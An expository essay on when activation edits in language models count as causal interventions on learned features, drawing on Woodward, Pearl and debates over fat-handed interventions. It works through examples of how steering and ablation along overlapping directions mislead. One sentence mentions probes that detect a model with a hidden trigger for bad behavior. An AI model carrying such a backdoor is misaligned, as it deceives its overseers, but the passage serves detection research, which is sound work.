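# When a learned feature counts as a manipulable cause of model behavior

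## Features, activation edits and the interventionist idea of a cause

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by examining the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. In a standard experiment called an activation edit, researchers pick out a pattern in those numbers that they take to represent some property, such as the harmfulness of a request. They strengthen or remove the pattern while the network runs, then compare the result with the unedited network's output. If a chatbot refuses a question it would otherwise have answered, they conclude that both the pattern and the property it represents are causes of refusal.

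Researchers often state this inference outright. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), steering methods, which add a vector to the network's internal state, "satisfy the criteria of causal interventions". In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), the experimenters subtract the direction for an object that is in a picture, add the direction for an object that is not, and count how often the model responds as if the second object were there. They take the success rate as an indicator that the two directions have a causal role inside the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, include the causal claim in their definition of a feature, which must be causally relevant to the concept it goes with. In what follows, "feature" means only a property that researchers think a network represents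 internally, which leaves open whether it causes anything.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual reasoning behind the experiment, which is that if a feature is causal, changing it should change behavior in a predictable way. That is plausible, but a successful edit shows only that behavior changed as predicted. To infer that the feature is causal, researchers also need the premise that nothing else about the edit could have produced the change. The same paper warns that a steering vector can unintentionally activate a correlated feature.

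Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Successful steering shows that researchers have a "control handle" on the behavior. It is a separate and stronger claim that the model has an internal variable for the concept and computes with it. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The count depends on how readers might interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results, and Joshi and colleagues present it that way.

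### What a transformer carries from layer to layer

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a list of numbers, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector, written h below. In a large model, it has thousands of entries.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive and do not overwrite it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues give the update at layer ℓ as

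h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

The activation vector at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

The additive design makes editing easy. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, it remains part of the total at every later layer unless a later part cancels it, and each later part computes its output from that total.

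Where in h should one look for a concept? Single entries, or neurons, are mostly a poor choice, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions, so that approximately

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each w is the write direction of one feature, the vector the network adds to the activation when the feature's value rises by one unit. Each a is that feature's value on the current input, or how strongly the network represents the property. The dot product of h with the feature's read direction recovers this value by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products.

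Read and write directions can differ. For example, a network might have two-entry activation vectors and two features, A with write direction (1, 0) and B with write direction (1, 1). If A has value a and B has value b, the activation vector is h = (a + b, b). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives a, so the read direction of A is (1, −1), although its write direction is (1, 0). The read and write directions are the same for every feature only if all the write directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another.

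Barez and colleagues, like most of the literature, use a single vector both to add a feature and to measure it. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If that is right, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal, so using one vector for both purposes can only be approximate.

How far the linear picture holds is unsettled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false for some models. They cite the success of probes, sparse autoencoders and steering as evidence for the weak version. Using steering as evidence risks circularity, because describing steering as a change in a concept already assumes that concepts are directions.

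### Finding a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. They collect vectors from texts that have the property and from texts that lack it, then fit a vector p and a constant b so that the score p·h + b is high for vectors h in the first group and low for those in the second. The fitted p is a candidate read direction.

The difference of means needs no training. For refusal, researchers average h over prompts that the model refuses, average it again over matched prompts that it answers, and subtract:

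v = mean(h on refused prompts) − mean(h on answered prompts)

Matching the two sets of prompts matters because v contains every average difference between them. If the refused prompts also tend to be longer or ruder, v will reflect length and rudeness too.

Sparse autoencoders start without any concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a long list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder multiplies z by a dictionary matrix D to rebuild h. Training minimizes, on average over a large body of text,

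‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of D is a candidate write direction. Researchers name it after training by looking at the texts on which the corresponding entry of z is largest.

The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions replaced GPT-4's real activations. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one. Joshi and colleagues point out that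 quite different dictionaries can score about equally well on the training objective, so a good score does not show that a dictionary's concepts are the model's own.

### Three kinds of edit

Editing activations tests whether later layers respond to a direction that one of these procedures finds. None of the procedures tests this on its own. Suppose v is a unit vector in that direction and v·h is the value along it.

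Steering adds the direction to h, multiplied by a strength α that the researcher chooses. Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction. A common variant replaces that part with its average value, because zero may be an unusual value for the model. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the model on a second input, the source, and copies the value from that run into the original one. Researchers often copy larger pieces this way, such as the whole output of an attention head. In the table, s is the activation vector on the source input, and the last two columns follow two made-up prompts.

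| Edit | Edited vector | Value if it starts at 0.5 | Value if it starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = 2 | h + αv | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | 0 | 0 |
| Interchange, source value 4 | h + (v·s − v·h)v | 4 | 4 |

Steering shifts the value from wherever it was. The other two edits fix it regardless of the prompt.

Researchers measure the effect of an edit by choosing a number computed from the output, such as the probability of a refusal, and comparing it with and without the edit. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the difference the indirect effect of the edited part. They also explain that experimenters seldom swap an entire layer because all the information in the model passes through it. Replacing the layer's whole state with the state from another input reproduces the output for that other input, which does not show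 which part mattered.

The size of the edit also matters. An interchange intervention uses a value that the model reaches on some input, whereas a steering strength is chosen because it changes the behavior. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the discrepancy in two combinations of model and task. In one, the steering vector achieved 54 percent of the reference effect but was 77 times as long as the median natural change in the activation between the source and target conditions. In the other, it achieved 82 percent and was 26 times as long. Steering at the natural size had almost no effect. Such a vector can be used to control the output, but it is weak evidence that the small natural variation along the same direction affects the output when nobody is editing.

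### Interventions and causes

Philosophers have developed an account of the conditions an experiment must meet to identify causes. Interventionist theories start from the idea that causes are "potentially means for manipulating their effects" (Woodward 2007).

The standard example is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle's position predicts storms very well, but pushing the needle doesn't start a storm. A causal graph of this example has three variables (pressure, reading and storm), with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Arrows run from pressure to reading and from pressure to storm, but there is no arrow between reading and storm.

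Observing a variable is different from setting it. Suppose pressure is low on 30 percent of days, a barometer reads low on exactly those days, and storms follow on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the rest. When someone observes a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.8. But if they hold the needle at "low" on a day picked at random, the probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, which is the overall storm rate.

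The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first quantity as P(storm | reading = low) and the second as P(storm | do(reading = low)). In his framework, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The "do" operation replaces the equation for the reading with "reading = low" and leaves the others unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the reading.

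Whether moving a barometer needle counts as setting it depends on how the manipulation is connected to everything else that affects the outcome. Peter Menzies and Huw Price suggested in 1993 that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why freedom is the wrong criterion. An experimenter may freely decide to push the needle down whenever she sees the pressure falling. Storms will then follow her pushes, even though the needle doesn't cause them. Woodward's account instead specifies the required connections through four conditions on an intervention variable I, which acts on X to find out whether X causes Y.

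1. I is the only cause of X, so that X's usual causes no longer have any say. Gluing the needle in place satisfies this. Leaning on it while the pressure still moves it does not, and is a soft intervention, one that shifts X without cutting off X's usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who hands out a useless drug breaks this condition if patients recover because they feel looked after. Taking the drug goes with recovery, and the drug has done nothing.
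3. I is not itself the effect of something that influences Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who watches the pressure before she pushes the needle fails here, since the falling pressure produces both the push and the storm.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. A gardener who tests a fertilizer by dissolving it in a full can of water has also changed how wet the soil is.

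The second and fourth conditions overlap, since a manipulation that disturbs another cause of Y usually affects Y by a second route. A manipulation that meets all four conditions is an ideal intervention. X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances under study, and the size of the effect is the difference in Y between setting X to one value and setting it to another. The definition includes the circumstances because the same change in X can have a large effect on Y in one setting and none in another.

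Critics have long objected that this definition is circular, because the four conditions themselves use causal terms. According to the encyclopedia entry, the account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but it is not viciously circular, because checking the conditions requires knowing how I relates to X and to the other causes of Y, not whether X causes Y. So a researcher who edits activations can learn a new causal fact from the edit only if they already know a good deal about what else the edit affects.

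### Why decoding a property does not show that the model uses it

A probe provides only observational evidence. It can find a direction that predicts a behavior without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Suppose a model's early layers detect that a prompt is about explosives, and this both raises the activation along some direction and, by a separate route, makes the model refuse. A probe on that direction will predict refusals accurately even if no later layer uses the direction.

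More data will not settle the matter. The encyclopedia entry gives a pair of equation systems that show why, and they carry over directly. Let T be the topic of the prompt, A the activation along the direction and R the tendency to refuse, with U and V for everything else that plays a part. In one model

A = aT + U and R = bT + cA + V

so the activation contributes to refusal with strength c. Now substitute the first equation into the second:

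A = aT + U and R = (b + ac)T + W, where W = cU + V

Interpreted as a causal model, this second system has no arrow from A to R. The two systems imply the same correlations among T, A and R, and a probe trained on any number of prompts will do equally well in both. They differ only in the effect of intervening on A. Raising A by one unit changes refusal by c in the first system and has no effect on it in the second.

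A probe can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Barez and colleagues note that it may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, or that the information may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers ignore it. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the property itself, or fit noise. To check for that last problem, researchers can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. This tests whether the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

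*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports an experiment on the model Qwen2.5-7B in which linear probes decoded error states about equally well at layers where steering had different effects. The probes scored about 0.96 across layers 16 to 22, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering produced a net gain of 13 on the validation set at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20. The length of the steering vectors also rose from 2.12 to 14.26 across layers 16 to 22, so the difference in gain may reflect steering strength as well as layer. Even so, the probe scores alone would have given no reason to prefer one layer to another.

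Such doubts pushed the field from probing towards editing. Mueller and colleagues trace the shift to around 2018, when researchers began using trained probes to modify activations, and to a 2020 method that scored individual neurons and attention heads by their indirect effects. Amnesic probing, from 2021, combines probing with editing. Researchers ablate the direction that a probe has found and test whether the model gets worse at its task. A drop in performance is some evidence that the model uses the information the probe detected, provided the ablation has not also removed other information. If performance does not drop, the same information may still be stored elsewhere in the model.

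Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detect a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale, even though the probes were built from generic question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger. Like a barometer, a probe used as an alarm only has to give warning at the right times. But anyone who wants to prevent the behavior, or promise that it will not occur, has to know what causes it.

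### Three questions about any edit

A network seems ideal for meeting Woodward's conditions. Its computation graph is, as Mueller and colleagues observe, already a complete causal graph of how input becomes output, and the experimenter can set any activation to any value. Replacing a whole activation vector with one chosen in advance meets all four conditions, because the edit sets the vector, the earlier layers no longer determine it, the software changes nothing else, and the choice does not depend on the prompt. Steering adds a vector to the existing activation, so the earlier layers still help determine the result and one condition fails. If a system steers only when a filter flags the prompt as harmful, the edit also depends on the prompt, and the harmfulness that triggers it may lead to refusal independently of the edit.

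These conclusions are about the activation vector, but researchers want to make claims about features. Features do not appear in the computation graph. The weights that define a feature's direction come from outside the network, from a probe, an average or an autoencoder. A feature's value also supervenes on the activation vector, meaning that the value cannot change unless the vector does. So researchers can only change the vector and describe that as a change in the feature. Whether a valid intervention on the vector is also an intervention on the feature depends on three questions.

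The edit may have changed the outcome through something other than the feature. The vector that raises "this request is harmful" may also raise something else that affects later layers, just as a doctor's visit brings reassurance along with the drug.

Many different activation vectors give a feature the same value. A claim about what would happen if the feature had that value covers all of these vectors, but an experiment tests only a few. The experiment may therefore not show whether the value determines the outcome regardless of how the researcher sets it.

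Pearl's operation replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged, which presupposes that the variables can vary separately. If two features share a direction, or if one is part of the definition of the other, a researcher may not be able to set one while holding the other fixed.

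## Fat-handed interventions, which reach the outcome by a second path

An experimenter who tries to change one variable often changes others as well. Scheines (2005), in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, uses the term "fat-hand" for such interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, cite Scheines when they define a fat-handed intervention as one that "influences its ultimate effect along two (or more) different causal paths".

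Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because multiple paths to the outcome are a problem only when at least one bypasses X, the variable under test. Woodward's second condition rules out such a path. A drug that lowers blood pressure, for example, may prolong life by protecting both the heart and the kidneys. Both paths run through blood pressure, so a trial of the drug is a fair test of what lower blood pressure does.

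### Separating the two paths

Suppose the outcome is Y = 2X + 3Z, and X and Z do not affect each other. A manipulation raises X by 1 and also raises Z by 0.5, so Y rises by 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. An ideal intervention that raised X by 1 would raise Y by only 2. An experimenter who reports 3.5 as the effect of X overstates it by 75 percent.

The experimenter can recover the 2 in three ways. They can hold Z fixed with a second intervention and repeat the manipulation, so that only X changes and Y rises by 2. If they know from earlier work that each unit of Z adds 3 to Y, they can subtract 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the observed 3.5. Without that knowledge, they can use a second manipulation with a different side effect. Suppose it raises X by 1 and Z by 0.2, and Y rises by 2.6. If a and b are the unknown strengths of X and Z, then a + 0.5b = 3.5 and a + 0.2b = 2.6, which gives b = 3 and a = 2. This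 last method assumes that the two effects add.

All of these corrections require the experimenter to know about Z. Scheines distinguishes a manipulation that affects Y through another measured variable, such as Z, from one that affects Y directly. If Z is measured, researchers can check whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z. He calls the direct kind "fatal to causal inference". But whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are in the causal graph. If someone later identifies and measures the variable that carries the second path, researchers can run the same check on it.

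The corrections also require knowing what moved Z. Suppose the manipulation acts directly only on X, and each unit of X raises Z by 0.5. The experimenter sees the same numbers as before, with X up by 1, Z up by 0.5 and Y up by 3.5. But 3.5 is now the correct answer, because X caused the change in Z, and subtracting 1.5 would introduce an error. *Causal inference on human behaviour* (Bailey, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a researcher who wants to know whether happiness improves health and might adjust for sleep quality. If happiness improves sleep and sleep improves health, the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. If sleep affects both happiness and health, failing to adjust for it exaggerates the effect. Both are plausible, and the researcher may not be able to tell which is true from data on the three variables.

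### Does obesity shorten life?

When different manipulations of a variable give different results, the problem may lie in the variable or only in the manipulations. Epidemiologists and philosophers have argued about which is true of obesity.

Many observational studies have estimated that obesity strongly raises mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that these studies never specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing. A person could reach the same index by different methods and face a different risk of death under each. The studies therefore violate the consistency condition, which requires every way of setting X to a given value to produce the same, or nearly the same, distribution of outcomes. They expected that reducing obesity through exercise would lower mortality more than reducing it through diet, and concluded that research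 meant to guide policy would do better to study behaviors that people can change.

In a well-run trial that assigns exercise at random, the assignment affects survival only through exercise, so it is an ideal intervention on exercise. The same assignment is a fat-handed intervention on obesity, because exercise also affects survival by strengthening the heart, even in people who lose no weight.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that Hernán and Taubman had confused a state with the means of producing it. P(death | do(obesity = x)) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Diet and exercise have their own effects, P(death | do(diet = z)) and P(death | do(exercise = w)). A difference between these effects doesn't imply that the effect of obesity is undefined.

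Pearl compares obesity to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, and each of these has side effects, but tire pressure still affects how bumpy a ride is. He adds that blood pressure would have no well-defined effects by Hernán and Taubman's standard, and asks why doctors would then measure it. This last argument is weaker than the others, since doctors could measure blood pressure to predict what will happen, as sailors do with barometers.

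He also explains why an intervention that nobody can carry out is still useful to consider. Researchers can vary cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but they use advertising experiments to estimate the effect of smoking on cancer. This is because people's responses to advertising differ between societies, whereas the biological effect of smoke on the lungs is fairly stable. Researchers who know that effect can predict the results of many policies that reduce smoking in different ways, such as taxes or school programs. These predictions are reliable only if the policies don't affect cancer by other routes, so anyone who applies Pearl's ideal quantity to a real policy has to deal with fat-handedness again.

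Pearl concedes that body mass index is a coarse proxy, and says that a long list of bodily characteristics would describe obesity better. His defense applies to the effect of that list. It does not show that body mass index, the variable in the studies that Hernán and Taubman criticized, has a single effect on mortality.

### A bad intervention or a bad variable

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, argues that two different problems can produce the same inconsistent results. A variable may have no definite effect on the outcome, so that even ideal interventions on it would give different results. Dong's main example is total cholesterol, which combines components with opposite effects on the heart. Alternatively, the variable may have a definite effect, but the available interventions are fat-handed to different degrees.

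Trial results alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In a made-up example, an exercise trial and a diet trial reduce obesity by the same amount, but exercise prevents 8 deaths per 1,000 people and diet prevents 5. The table splits these totals in two ways.

| Deaths prevented per 1,000 | Exercise | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 5 |
| Definite effect: by other routes | 4 | 1 |
| Definite effect: through obesity | 4 | 4 |
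| No definite effect: by other routes | 1 | 1 |
| No definite effect: through obesity | 7 | 4 |

In the first split, reducing obesity prevents 4 deaths however people do it, and the trials differ only in their side effects. In the second, the benefit of reducing obesity itself depends on the method, perhaps because exercise and diet remove fat from different parts of the body.

The two diagnoses have different remedies. If obesity has no definite effect, researchers should probably replace it with more specific variables. If the trials are merely fat-handed, Dong treats the side effects as another source of bias, which researchers should remove where possible. With data on how exercise affects mortality in people whose weight stays the same, they could subtract that effect. If they can measure an intermediate variable on the second path, they can adjust for it. To find out which diagnosis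 is right, they need to study how fatty tissue causes disease, and Dong points out that Hernán and Taubman's argument provides no evidence about this.

Dong calls an intervention well-defined if the effect of interest is definite under conceivable ideal interventions and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. Because of the second requirement, Dong accepts that Hernán and Taubman would be justified in calling interventions on obesity ill-defined if no reliable data exist for correcting the side effects, so the remaining dispute is mostly about evidence.

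Good theory can make up for the lack of a clean experiment. Woodward's example is the moon's effect on the tides. Every physically possible way of doubling the moon's distance might also disturb the tides by some other route, but we can still calculate from Newtonian mechanics what the change in distance alone would do. Medicine and the social sciences rarely have laws of this kind, although knowledge of mechanisms can provide part of the answer. In *Soft control*, Friend (2024) sees a difficulty for Woodward's theory itself, because some interventions that researchers might need to test causes also affect variables off the path being tested.

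### Psychological interventions

Researchers can decide at random which students receive feedback and then measure how much they learn, but it is harder to intervene on a state of mind. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, considers whether negative thoughts cause anxiety. To test this, a psychologist would have to change people's negative thoughts without changing anything else that affects anxiety. But talking to patients about their thoughts may also give them hope, distract them or change how they interpret their symptoms. Eronen argues that interventions on psychological variables are typically fat-handed in this way.

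He uses the term slightly more broadly than this report does, to mean interventions that change several variables at once. A therapy that also improves a patient's vocabulary changes a second variable, but this doesn't invalidate the experiment unless vocabulary affects anxiety. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the extra variables usually affect the outcome. That is a reasonable assumption for closely connected states such as mood, worry and attention. Treatments also often combine several elements by design. *Psychopathological networks* (2022), which cites Eronen, gives the example of cognitive behavioral therapy for sleep problems, which may restrict patients' time asleep and try to change their thinking in the same program.

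Eronen's second point is that psychologists mostly can't measure a fat-handed intervention's side effects and correct for them, because psychological measurement is too unreliable to establish what an intervention changed and by how much. In the example Y = 2X + 3Z, if the experimenter's estimate of the change in Z could be off by 0.3 in either direction, the corrected effect of X could come out anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. If the experimenter hasn't thought to measure Z, they can't correct for it.

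Current practice partly supports this pessimism. *Making inferential leaps* (2022), another paper that Eronen's article influenced, cites a 2020 review by Chester and Lasko, which found that most psychological manipulations were either not validated or checked only against measures that should change with the target. Such a check can confirm that the target changed, but to detect a fat-handed intervention, experimenters would also have to check that other plausible causes of the outcome did not change.

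Holding those other causes fixed is also difficult. In an earlier version of the argument (2018), Eronen wrote that this seems realistic only for groups, since random assignment balances other causes on average. We can't tell from an average what causes anxiety in any one patient. A randomized trial can still show that a therapy reduces anxiety, even if nobody knows which of the mental changes it produced was responsible.

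### Soft interventions

Eronen says that psychological interventions are usually both soft and fat-handed. The two properties are independent. A soft intervention on X lets X's usual causes keep affecting it, but need not reach the outcome by a second path.

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with income and health. A researcher who assigned each person an income at random would cut the link between income and social background. This would be very expensive, and unethical if some people received too little to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to what people already earn is a soft intervention, because education and family background still affect their total income. For mental states, soft interventions may be the only option. Eberhardt and Scheines cite Campbell's argument that nobody can make a person's belief independent of all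 their earlier beliefs and experiences, or at least that doing so would make it doubtful whether they were still the same person.

Soft interventions can show that one variable affects another. If the experimenter randomly decides who receives the supplement, and the supplement affects health only through income, then a difference in health between the two groups shows that income affects health. Scheines shows how to calculate the size of the effect when the relationships are linear. If the intervention changes X by α, and each unit of X changes Y by β, then the intervention changes Y by αβ, and dividing by α gives β. This works even if an unmeasured factor, such as social background, influences both X and Y, because a randomly assigned intervention is unrelated to that factor.

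The calculation fails when a soft intervention is also fat-handed. In the running example, a random nudge that raises X by 1 and Z by 0.5 raises Y by 3.5. Dividing by the change in X gives an estimate of 3.5, which includes the whole side effect through Z. Eronen describes psychological interventions as both soft and fat-handed. In 2018 he wrote that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. In 2020 he made the milder claim that nobody knows how far such interventions help.

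Soft interventions even have an advantage for mapping a whole network of causes, because they leave the arrows into a variable in place. Cutting those arrows destroys the evidence of what normally causes the variable. Eberhardt and Scheines proved that one experiment is enough to find the causal structure among any number of variables if researchers can apply independent soft interventions to several variables at once. With interventions that cut the arrows, the corresponding bound for N variables is log₂(N) + 1 experiments, or 4 experiments for 8 variables. If researchers can intervene on only one variable per experiment, both kinds of intervention may need as many as N − 1 experiments.

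These results depend on strong assumptions: no unmeasured common causes, no feedback loops, and no two causal paths that cancel each other out. The soft method also needs more statistical tests, and therefore more data. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude fat-hand interventions that change two variables in a correlated way, and note that their results do not hold in general for such interventions.

Eberhardt's later paper *Direct Cause* shows what soft interventions can add and why they are hard to use. He constructs two causal models with three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones. In one model x affects z directly, and in the other it affects z only through y. He chooses the probabilities so that the models produce identical data under passive observation and under every arrow-cutting intervention on the observed variables. The models produce different data under a soft intervention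 that raises the probability that y equals 1 from 0.8 to 0.85 only when x and one of the hidden variables both equal 1.

However, an experimenter who cannot observe the hidden variable has no obvious way to make this change. A different soft intervention on y, which alters its behavior only when x equals 0 and the same hidden variable equals 1, leaves the models indistinguishable. Eberhardt concludes that researchers can usually cut the arrows into a variable without knowing its causes, but that they need to know the causal structure already for many soft interventions. Simple soft interventions, such as an income supplement, are an exception. His two models also require an exact coincidence among their probabilities, although with limited data an approximate one would mislead researchers too.

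### What a fat-handed result licenses

A fat-handed experiment can still be sound as a test of the manipulation itself. If the experimenter assigns the manipulation at random, the difference in outcomes measures its total effect across all paths. In the running example, the manipulation does raise Y by 3.5.

The 3.5 increase in Y doesn't show that X contributed anything. If the true equation were Y = 7Z, the same manipulation would raise Y by 3.5, and X would have no effect. If it were Y = 2X − 4Z, the manipulation would leave Y unchanged even though X matters. To draw a conclusion about X, the experimenter needs at least a limit on the side effect. For example, if other evidence shows that Z accounts for at most 2 of the 3.5, X must account for at least 1.5.

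The total effect may also change when the manipulation is used in another population. If it raises Z by only 0.1 there, Y will rise by 2.3, although X has the same effect as before. A clinic can rely on a sleep program's total effect if it offers the same program to patients like those in the trial, but if it wants to keep the sleep restriction and drop the work on patients' thinking, it has to know how much each part contributes.

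## What else changes when a model is steered along a direction

An experimenter can set every number in a neural network exactly, whereas a psychologist cannot set one of a patient's beliefs and leave the rest alone. The experimenter can also record all the numbers before and after an edit and rerun the same prompt without it. This removes the measurement errors that Eronen thought would stop psychologists from correcting a fat-handed intervention. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) list precise control over single concepts among the advantages of editing activations. They also write that researchers can verify what a representation causes by steering it and observing the output.

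Replacing the activation vector with numbers chosen in advance is an ideal intervention on it, so this confidence is justified for the vector, but not for features. If an edit adds v to h, the value of a feature with read direction r changes by r·v, which is zero only if r and v are perpendicular. A vector chosen with one feature in mind will rarely be exactly perpendicular to the read directions of all the others. The experimenter knows how every number in the activation vector changed, but needs those read directions to know which features changed, and at best has estimates of a few.

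When steering changes two features, both changes describe the same change in the activation vector h, so the first does not cause the second. If later layers use the second feature, the edit affects the output by a path that bypasses the first. This makes the edit a fat-handed intervention on the first feature, even though it is an ideal intervention on h.

### Two overlapping features

Two features and a two-number activation vector are enough to show how this misleads. Let x be how strongly a network represents a request as harmful, and y how strongly it represents the request as rude. Their write directions are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, so

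h = xa + yb = (x + 0.6y, 0.8y)

Later layers turn the features into a refusal score, Y = 2x + 3y. For a request with x = y = 1, h is (1.6, 0.8) and Y is 5.

The second entry of h is 0.8y, so multiplying it by 1.25 gives y. Subtracting 0.6y from the first entry leaves x. The read direction of y is therefore (0, 1.25) and the read direction of x is (1, −0.75). The −0.75 cancels the rudeness that b adds to the first entry.

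| Edit | x | y | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
| Add a | 2 | 1 | 7 | +2 |
| Take a unit step along x's read direction | 2.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 | +0.25 |
| Subtract a | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Project out a | −0.6 | 1 | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Project out x's read direction | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

Adding a raises Y by 2, which is the true effect of one unit of harmfulness. But a researcher might instead steer with a probe trained to detect harmfulness. A perfect probe points along (1, −0.75), and a step of length one in this direction adds (0.8, −0.6) to h. This raises x by 1.25, which adds 2.5 to Y, and lowers y by 0.75, which subtracts 2.25. Refusal rises by only 0.25, so the researcher may conclude that the network detects harmfulness without using it, even though harmfulness does cause refusal.

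The last three rows all try to remove harmfulness, but they give different estimates of how much it matters. Subtracting a gives the right answer here because x happens to be 1. Projecting out a, the usual form of ablation, removes everything that lies along a, which is a·h = 1.6. Rudeness contributes 0.6 of that, so x ends up at −0.6 instead of 0. The same error occurs on requests that are rude but harmless (x = 0, y = 1). Projecting out a lowers Y from 3 to 1.8, so refusal appears to depend on harmfulness even though the request isn't harmful.

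Projecting out x's read direction, r, sets x to 0 but also raises y to 1.6, and the two changes almost cancel. To remove x correctly on any request, the experimenter has to measure x with r and subtract it along the other vector, a, replacing h with h − (r·h)a.

### Directions from confounded data

Difference-of-means vectors can go wrong even if the researcher uses them only for writing. Suppose that in the researcher's prompts x is 1 in the harmful group and 0 in the harmless group, and that the harmful requests are also ruder, with y higher by 0.5 on average. The difference between the two average activation vectors is then

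v = a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4)

Adding v raises x by 1 and y by 0.5, so Y rises by 3.5 instead of 2. Collecting more prompts from the same source only makes the estimate of a + 0.5b more precise. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder will not recover either one separately.

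If the prompts were not matched for rudeness, a researcher who knows the read direction for rudeness, (0, 1.25), can still detect the problem by computing (0, 1.25)·v = 0.5, and can correct it by subtracting 0.5b from v.

### The general rule and a correction based on it

With more features, the Gram matrix G summarizes the overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of write directions wᵢ and wⱼ. In the example it has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. Taking the dot product of h with wᵢ gives

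wᵢ·h = Gᵢ₁z₁ + Gᵢ₂z₂ + …

where the z's are the feature values, so every overlapping feature contributes. The read directions come from the inverse matrix:

rᵢ = (G⁻¹)ᵢ₁w₁ + (G⁻¹)ᵢ₂w₂ + …

In the example, G⁻¹ has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 elsewhere, and 1.5625a − 0.9375b equals (1, −0.75). Adding wᵢ to h changes only feature i, whereas adding rᵢ changes each feature j by (G⁻¹)ᵢⱼ. None of this holds if the network represents more features than it has dimensions, because G then has no inverse.

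Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, use the inverse Gram matrix to keep steering for one value from affecting others. They took climate questions from StackExchange and steered a model's answers towards accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, or obligations to future generations. To get each direction, they prompted the model with a persona that holds the value and subtracted the average activation under neutral prompts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, directions of this general kind overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. The correction replaces each direction dᵢ with (G⁻¹)ᵢ₁d₁ + (G⁻¹)ᵢ₂d₂ + …, where G is the matrix of dot products between the directions, so that the edit has a dot product of zero with the directions for the other values.

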